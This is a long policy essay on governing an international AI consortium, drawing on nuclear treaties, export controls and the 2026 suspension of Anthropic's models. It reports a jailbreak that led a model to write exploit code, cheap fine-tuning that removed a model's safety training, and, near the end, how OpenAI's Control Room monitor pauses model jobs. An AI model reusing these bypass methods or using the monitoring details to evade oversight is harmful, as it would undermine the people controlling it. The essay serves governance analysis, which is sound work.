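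Inspections can make it easier to check whether members keep their other promises, but governments and companies often resist being inspected. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect trade secrets. The IAEA agreed its standard terms for nuclear inspection only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. A Collaborative should write inspection into its founding agreement, because members that already have access will have little reason to accept it later. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine randomly chosen racks of chips without seeing what the chips are computing.

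### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known exchange of technology for promises is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities. (Here "safeguards" means accounting and inspection, not measures built into a product.) In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have the technology agree to help others use it.

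The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had tested them before 1967. They promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Any party that supplies nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons must ensure that IAEA safeguards apply.

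Under these safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, install seals and cameras, and look for anything missing. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. An AI inspector has no comparable threshold, because one page of output containing a working attack could do more harm than a billion tokens of tutoring.

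The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't ban all military uses of nuclear material. For example, a country may take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, as long as it doesn't make a bomb. A Collaborative's agreement could follow this precedent and ban specific acts rather than all military use.

Almost every country has joined the NPT, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did. A member can benefit from the treaty and then leave. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice, and a departing country keeps its trained scientists and, unless the supplier can recover them, its reactors. A member that had only hosted access to a Collaborative's AI would keep much less after leaving, mainly the answers it had saved and whatever it had trained on them.

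Many countries without nuclear weapons also resent the bargain, which they see as unequal, especially since the five weapon states have not disarmed. A Collaborative with a permanent top grade of membership would invite the same complaint.

### Belfield's version for AI

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would apply the bargain to chips. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier development and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", participating countries would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed to comply could regain access by correcting the problem.

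Chips give suppliers unusually strong leverage. Few companies make them, and many steps in production depend on a single firm, whereas each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also hard to stockpile because better ones keep replacing them, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. The controls could be narrow, since only about one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip.

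Belfield acknowledges that controls give people a reason to smuggle chips, train models with fewer of them or build their own chip industry. He also accepts that excluded countries may see the division as unfair, and that China may see the agreement as hostile. He replies that existing American export controls already create these problems, while his agreement would at least give countries a way to gain access.

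The proposal also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power. If developers find methods that need far less, the chip suppliers will lose much of their leverage. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1 as a warning, because the company trained it under severe export restrictions. But an operator can withdraw hosted access to a model no matter how much computing power it took to train, so a Collaborative could offer hosted access alongside chips.

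Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, partly because of fears of espionage and partly because China objects to the chip controls. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, negotiated the NPT together because both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. If China stayed outside, countries that rejected the AI bargain could still get models from Chinese developers.

Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies train frontier models together. Members might have to join the chip agreement first. The computing sites would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield compares this partnership with a project run by a company and one run by a single state. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding misuse and avoiding a race, second for security, behind a national project,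 and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he leaves out a broader coalition, which might be more legitimate.

Belfield expects Washington to make the main decisions after consulting its allies, whose strongest protest would be to leave. Some allies have bargaining power, since the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan manufactures the chips. They could threaten to start a joint project without the United States, but Belfield doubts the threat would be very credible, partly because East Asian allies depend on American defence. His partnership would therefore do little to reassure a government that mainly fears being cut off by the United States.

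### What nuclear cooperation led to

India's first nuclear test is the classic example of a peaceful-use promise that failed. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no effective right to inspect. The reactor started up in 1960, and India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel.

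In 1971, Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian technology for an explosion. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its cooperation, and the main supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls. India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

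The CIRUS agreement predated the NPT, and India never signed the treaty, so CIRUS is not a failure of the NPT. CIRUS shows what can happen when a supplier relies on a vague promise, can't check that it is kept, and delivers something it can't take back. A Collaborative would repeat all three mistakes if it sent a model's weights to a government in return for a general promise of peaceful use.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) later examined whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that civilian cooperation trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and makes leaders more confident that it will succeed.

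One difficulty is reverse causation. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear help, so cooperation could accompany weapons programmes without causing them. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but researchers can't measure a leader's secret intentions. Even if cooperation does raise the risk, the risk can still be low, since most countries that received civilian help never sought a bomb.

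Other researchers questioned whether ordinary civilian help was the main danger. Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or extracting plutonium, made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a link between weapons programmes and IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle. Their result suggests that distributing technology through an international body such as a Collaborative doesn't make it safe.

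Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes give countries useful technical skills, but argues that they also make other governments more likely to notice secret weapons work, and leave a country vulnerable to sanctions because it often depends on foreign fuel and reactors. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States got South Korea to drop plans to buy a French plutonium extraction plant, partly by using its influence over the country's civilian nuclear programme.

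Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the two measured different things. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements, including training and research cooperation, while Miller studied countries that were running or building power reactors. A country can learn a great deal from a research reactor like CIRUS without depending on foreigners for its electricity.

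A Collaborative that gives members weights and trains their engineers increases what they can do alone, as CIRUS did for India. Hosted access keeps members dependent on continued supply, as imported reactor fuel does, and lets the operator see much of what they do. Miller's results are therefore more reassuring about hosted access than about sharing weights. The comparison is imperfect because a country can switch AI suppliers much faster than it can replace a nuclear power station.

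### How governments have selected AI partners

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most detailed attempt to sort countries by how much advanced AI they could receive. It placed them in three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, faced few limits on chips.
- About 120 other countries faced national caps, generally equivalent to some 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. Approved companies could exceed these caps under security conditions, and a government could obtain a higher one by agreement with Washington.
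- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off.

The rule also created the first American export controls on model weights. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the most trusted countries. Open-weight models were exempt. The threshold for closed models would rise as open-weight models improved, because there was little point in restricting closed models weaker than those anyone could download.

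The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The rule had even divided the European Union, placing France and Germany in the top group and Poland and Portugal below them. Since the caps never operated, nobody knows whether they would have slowed the spread of dangerous AI. But the rule's early withdrawal shows how much political trouble publicly ranking friendly countries can cause.

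In June 2026, after the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Delegates raised the idea with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner. The G7 put it to the heads of AI companies the next day, though diplomats expected no statement on it that day (Sunniva Rose, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

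Trusting a company is different from trusting its country, because a bank can give named employees access without giving any to the country's intelligence service, and the operator can hold the bank to a contract. But if only companies get the model, hospitals and water systems in countries without large firms may be left out.

The criteria for the White House's list of partners were unclear, so the list did little to show what makes a partner trustworthy. A country left off such a list has no reason to improve its security, because it doesn't know what standard it has to meet. It may instead lobby or look for another supplier.

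The United States has also built Pax Silica, a group of partners around the AI supply chain. Seven countries launched it in December 2025. By August 2026, 25 had signed its main declaration on supply chains, and 35 had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers call the group a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in chip production.

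A smaller group went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) cites a State Department release that lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeats a Financial Times count of nine. The State Department's count is probably right, since its release names every signatory.

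The signatories agreed to identify and protect sensitive technology, including knowledge and manufacturing equipment, that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. They agreed to do the same for infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes preventing unauthorised transfers and leaks of sensitive knowledge as a central aim.

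These commitments resemble some of the conditions a Collaborative would need, but the declaration relies on members to enforce their own policies and doesn't promise them a frontier model. Views about which countries to trust can also change quickly. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, half of the declaration's ten members, were in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule less than two years earlier. Governments may choose partners for their money, minerals or location as well as their security, so a Collaborative should assess each member's security separately instead of relying on its place in an alliance.

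### China's alternative

China offers countries another route to AI through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

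More countries joined two weeks later, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026), and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026).

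WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). It has no frontier model to share, so it is not yet a Collaborative. But Chinese companies already publish strong open-weight models, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 at the same Shanghai conference. Members can therefore combine WAICO's political support with models that anyone can download.

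According to India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, the United States prefers trusted networks and conditional access while China offers broad participation, but both want other countries to adopt their technology. A country that builds its services on Chinese models and infrastructure may also come to depend on them, though it can keep the weights it has already downloaded.

The Chinese route has weaker protection against misuse. An expert writing for CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. The expert suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging better safety testing. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He expects China to remain committed to open models for now, but warns that the conditions behind this commitment could change.

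### Whether exclusion backfires

Exclusion may make the world less safe if it drives people towards systems that nobody monitors. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative displaces risk instead of reducing it. Some users turn to informal channels, some become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and others move to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, the governments that imposed the restriction may see less of how AI is used.

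Chinese officials and media make a related economic argument. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" and says that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and make Western companies lose customers.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions do more harm than good. One smuggling network, which American prosecutors had broken up by December 2025, handled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or about 2 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to China that October. Other networks may have moved many more. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which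 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees used banned public AI tools. This is good evidence that employees evade company bans, but they can open a website much more easily than a country can acquire a frontier model.

The best reply to the objection is to compare what a country would do if excluded with what it would do as a member. If the Collaborative admits a government that wants a model for cyberattacks, and has no effective checks, that government gets the model immediately. If it is kept out, it must steal the model, build its own or wait for an open-weight equivalent, and defenders can use the delay to repair their systems. Admission also doesn't guarantee restraint, as India's use of the CIRUS reactor shows. Exclusion backfires only if it makes a country start or speed up a programme whose danger outweighs the benefit of that delay.

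This reply is strong for the newest cyber model but weak for ordinary services. Refusing a country a tutoring or health model protects nobody when the country can download a similar one, and it gives the government a reason to distrust the Collaborative. The reply is also weak for countries that would soon match the frontier anyway, because refusal would delay them only briefly and may cause lasting resentment.

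Gomes accepts a version of this distinction. He expects that pairing a restriction with supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, would keep more activity where auditors can see it, though determined evaders would still leave. Graded membership follows the same approach. Gomes would prefer to distribute weights widely and build checks into the chips that run them, but this would need trustworthy hardware almost everywhere, and older chips without the checks would remain in use for years.

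Researchers removed much of the safety training from an OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. A Collaborative should therefore grant permission to retrain a hosted model separately from permission to use it, and test each retrained version before anyone uses it.

Countries that the Collaborative doesn't trust with the frontier model could still receive older models, finished repairs and a published list of the conditions for more access. Some governments would refuse those conditions, but a country that wanted better hospitals more than a hacking tool would have a reason to accept them. The other members could also learn something about a country's intentions from its willingness to admit inspectors.

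## Deciding who can release, suspend and expel

Inspections are useful only if someone can act on what the inspectors find. The founders have to decide who approves a new model, who changes a member's level of access, who cuts off a user or a country, who takes charge after a leak, and who can expel a member. If the charter doesn't assign these powers, the company that runs the model and its host state will exercise them, because they control the machines.

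### Matching the rule to the decision

| Decision | Time available | Can the Collaborative reverse it? | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a new model through hosted access | Weeks | Yes, except for answers already given | Members by majority, after independent tests |
| Releasing weights | Months | No | Members by a large majority, after independent tests |
| Changing a member's tier | Days or weeks | Yes | Technical staff applying published criteria, with a right of appeal |
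| Cutting off a user | Minutes | Yes | The operator's duty officer |
| Suspending a member | Hours | Yes, though its services suffer | The technical director, until members can vote |
| Responding to a leak | Hours | Partly | The technical director, who must inform every member |
| Expelling a member | Months | With difficulty | Members by a large majority, without the accused member's vote |

Releasing weights needs the strictest rule because it cannot be undone. One officer can safely have the power to cut off a user, since a user cut off by mistake loses a few hours of work. Suspending a country is harder to get right. Its hospitals may rely on the service, but a cyberattack could be over before the members vote. The director could suspend the country immediately, and the suspension would lapse after 72 hours unless members confirmed it. Without this time limit, a director could punish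 a member indefinitely by never calling the vote.

### Unanimity, weighted votes and technical authority

Unanimity protects members from being outvoted, but it lets any one of them block a decision. If each of 20 members independently had a 95 per cent chance of supporting a sensible release, all 20 would agree only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A member can also withhold its consent to get something unrelated. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 but was not admitted until March 2024, because Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval. Turkey's parliament approved the application in January 2024, and within days the United States approved the sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey wanted. An accused member could also block its own suspension or expulsion if it had a vote.

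Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they pay more or use the service more. Decisions are faster because a few large members can pass them. But one member with enough votes can block a decision or pass it alone.

Delegating these decisions to technical staff is the fastest method, and the staff can be experts who don't answer to any one government. They can still be captured by the operator, which supplies much of their data and may be their next employer. They also have no special authority on political questions, such as how much risk is worth taking for better medicine.

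The IAEA combines expert inspection with a political board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes a board of 35 countries, with 13 seats guaranteed to those with advanced nuclear technology and 22 filled by election. If the board concludes that a country has broken its obligations, it can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't impose penalties itself. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council didn't impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that countries with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

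A Collaborative can give its technical staff more power than the IAEA has, because they can suspend a member's access without an army or a trade embargo. This power is effective against every member except the one that hosts the machines.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

The United States once tried to abolish the veto for nuclear offences. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in a speech on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It alone would research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could detect misuse only if it knew more about the subject than anyone else.

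Baruch worried about how quickly the world could respond to a violation. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted to make the seizure itself an offence, with penalties fixed in advance. A country that seized a Collaborative's data centre might be able to use the model the same day, so the members would need protections that take effect before any vote, such as keys that expire.

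The UN Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Time reported that America's friends Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked the plan's inflexibility over the veto. The commission nevertheless adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia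 Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it. The US Department of Energy says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

A softer voting rule probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the negotiations, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Another obstacle was that other countries had to accept controls while the United States still had its bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on this history to argue that rivals won't see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

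Dean Acheson's committee had drafted an earlier version of the Baruch Plan without the clause on punishment, and he thought Moscow would read that clause as a threat of war. Punishing a great power over an atomic bomb might have meant war under any voting rule. Cutting off a country's hosted access carries much less risk, so a ban on vetoes is more realistic for a Collaborative than it was for Baruch.

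### Intelsat and weighted votes

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes Intelsat as a less demanding precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was an international organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

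Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent under the first agreement. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed at least some European votes to pass these decisions.

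If members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. If the other three countries sided with Washington, the Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The arrangement was quick to set up. The US Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, the members signed their agreement two years later, and the satellites covered the globe by 1969. The Americans got favourable terms partly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat, though the transition lasted until 1979.

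A Collaborative could copy the 60-day rule for spending decisions. A deadline for releasing weights should have the opposite effect, keeping the model hosted if members can't agree. Weighting votes by use would be a mistake, because it would reward members for sending more requests while the Collaborative was trying to limit how much each could copy. Intelsat also had an easier task, because armed forces set up separate satellite systems for their secret communications and a satellite network, unlike model weights, couldn't be stolen by copying a file.

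Forethought turned the idea into a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founding members would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would have no vote.

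The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the agreement, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The United States would have more voting power than its 52 per cent share suggests. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of those votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only real check would then be the required consent of six founders, which the plain-English treaty text at the end of the proposal omits.

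Enforcement is an even bigger problem. A penalty against the United States would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it with its 52 per cent share. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The founders could exclude the accused member's votes and require two-thirds of the rest, which would be 32 of the remaining 48 percentage points if all shares voted. Washington might refuse to join on those terms, and Forethought chose the 52 per cent share mainly to make American participation feasible.

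### The American order of June 2026

The events of June 2026 show how much power a host state has when no treaty limits it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

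On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The government cited national security and feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

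The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that customers also had to look for hidden connections to the models, such as a sales or coding tool that sent a foreign employee's request to Fable without anyone choosing that model.

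Export controls were a poor tool for this problem because they restrict what foreigners can receive, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the order would have cut off a hospital in Canada while leaving that criminal's access intact.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

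Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no uplift and would rate near the bottom of the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. The government hasn't published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence or misjudged the Amazon findings.

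The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of Anthropic's models. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but foreign users could not check whether they had lost access because of a security problem or a domestic dispute.

The government first eased its restrictions on Friday, 26 June, when a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the approved partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The foreign organisations in Project Glasswing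 were not among them. When the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its partners abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

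OpenAI was affected too. At the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government.

There is a fair argument for letting someone pause a widely used model within minutes, since a suspected flaw calls for speed and an 18-day suspension does less damage than a serious attack. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the pause needed no written evidence and had no expiry date or appeal.

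If a Collaborative recorded every user's nationality, it could comply with a similar order without shutting down the whole service. But the host could then exclude foreigners with little disruption to its own citizens. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, and their complaints may have helped to end the suspension. Members might be safer if the host couldn't suspend their access without also suspending its own.

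### The dispute over British testing

Three months later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it.

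The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in the Straits Times and based on an 11 October Telegraph article, reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release.

The official's reason for testing first had some merit, because a model that can find flaws in American government systems is dangerous to share before someone repairs them. But Britain has the same interest in repairing its own systems, and the delay would have left it waiting for a foreign government to finish. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners, so other members of a Collaborative could hardly expect better treatment.

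No published law or order required the companies to comply. A treaty that limited only formal export controls would not have covered this request, although the request affected Britain in much the same way as a formal control would have. So the charter would have to guarantee a result, for example that every designated testing institute gets a new model on the same day.

### Terms that could bind a host state

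A company can't promise foreigners that it will disobey its own government, so the host state would have to sign the treaty itself. The treaty could include several specific commitments:

- The host may suspend access only for reasons listed in the treaty, such as an attack in progress or a jailbreak with serious uplift. It must give its evidence to an independent technical panel within two days.
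- An emergency suspension ends after a week unless the other members vote to extend it.
- Any suspension applies equally to the host's own companies and agencies. This term would have prevented the order in which access returned in June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones.
- The host gives members a standing export licence in legislation, so that a government department can't cancel it by letter.
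- The host may not use informal pressure on the operator to achieve what the treaty forbids.

The host's intelligence agencies would probably object to sharing evidence, and the panel would need members with security clearances. The ban on informal pressure would be the hardest term to enforce, because a phone call leaves little trace.

American courts have enforced a treaty of this kind at least once. Under its 1947 agreement with the United Nations (UN), the United States must let foreign missions to the UN operate in New York. In 1987, Congress passed a law to close the mission of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). A federal judge ruled the next year that the mission could stay open because Congress had not clearly stated its intent to override the agreement. A later Congress could override such a treaty by stating that intent clearly, since under American law a new statute prevails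 over an older treaty.

In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the General Assembly. Most UN members considered this a breach of the agreement. They couldn't force Washington to admit him, so they moved the debate to Geneva, where he spoke that December.

A Collaborative would likewise benefit from a fallback, such as a second full site in another country. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing power outside the United States. It also divides the encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds agree, and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres.

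A kill switch lets members stop a host from seizing the data centres and keeping the model for itself. If the host cuts them off, they need a second site with its own machines and weights to keep the service running. If nine capitals each had a kill switch, any of them could use it to blackmail the project, so the founders might require two or three countries to act together. None of this would help much if the host captured a running copy before anyone reacted.

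Allies that supply the chip industry also have some leverage outside the treaty, and Forethought suggests they could threaten to withhold those supplies. Withholding supplies would also hurt the allies and take months to have an effect, so the threat might deter a host from leaving permanently but not from suspending access for 18 days.

### What Turkey lost and kept when it left the F-35 programme

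A member is easiest to expel when it holds little of value and supplies nothing essential. Turkey joined the American-led F-35 fighter programme in 2002. It planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. It also agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and the United States feared that the S-400's radar would gather data on how to detect the F-35.

The United States pressured Turkey in stages. In April 2019 it stopped sending the country F-35 equipment, and in June it announced that Turkish pilots would have to leave their American training base by 31 July. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July anyway. Five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. American officials said the other partners agreed, while Turkey called the decision unfair and unilateral.

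Expelling Turkey cost both sides money. The Pentagon expected to spend between $500 million and $600 million on moving production to other suppliers. Turkey stood to lose more than $9 billion in future work, and it had already put about $1.4 billion into the programme. The break was also slower than the announcement suggested. Replacing the suppliers took time, so Turkish factories were due to keep making parts until 2022, three years after Turkey's removal.

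Turkey never received its F-35s. The first ones built for it had stayed in the United States for training, and the US Air Force later bought eight of them. But Turkey kept its factories and what its engineers had learned. Turkish Aerospace Industries, which had made centre fuselages for the F-35, flew a Turkish fighter called Kaan in February 2024. Turkey had started that project years before its expulsion, and the prototype used American engines. Still, work on the F-35 had given Turkish companies experience in making parts for a stealth aircraft.

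A Collaborative could withdraw hosted access the same day, so hosted access resembles the aircraft that never left American soil. Weights would be harder to recall from an expelled member, because the member could copy them. The Collaborative should revoke the site's keys and remove its drives, if it still can, before announcing the expulsion.

The Turkish factories also show why a Collaborative should not rely on one member for anything it can't get elsewhere. If a country makes the chips or hosts the only data centre, the others may tolerate serious violations because they depend on it. The charter should name backup suppliers. A suspended member should still receive safe services such as medical advice, so that patients don't suffer for their government's conduct.

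The American decision failed in its immediate aim of getting Turkey to give up the S-400, but it did stop Turkey from operating the system's radar alongside its own F-35s. A Collaborative may face the same choice with a member that won't give up a forbidden project. Expulsion would limit what the project could gain from the Collaborative, but it might also end the inspections that let other members monitor it.

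### What an emergency shutdown can still achieve

An operator can stop a hosted model quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job in the company's research that uses a model. According to the paper, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. Monitoring software can flag the job, or pause it if the risk is high enough. Each time the job requests more output from the model, the machine running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the machines temporarily store recent permissions to save time. If the control system breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the machines reject all requests until it works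 again. The system covers OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public services have separate emergency procedures.

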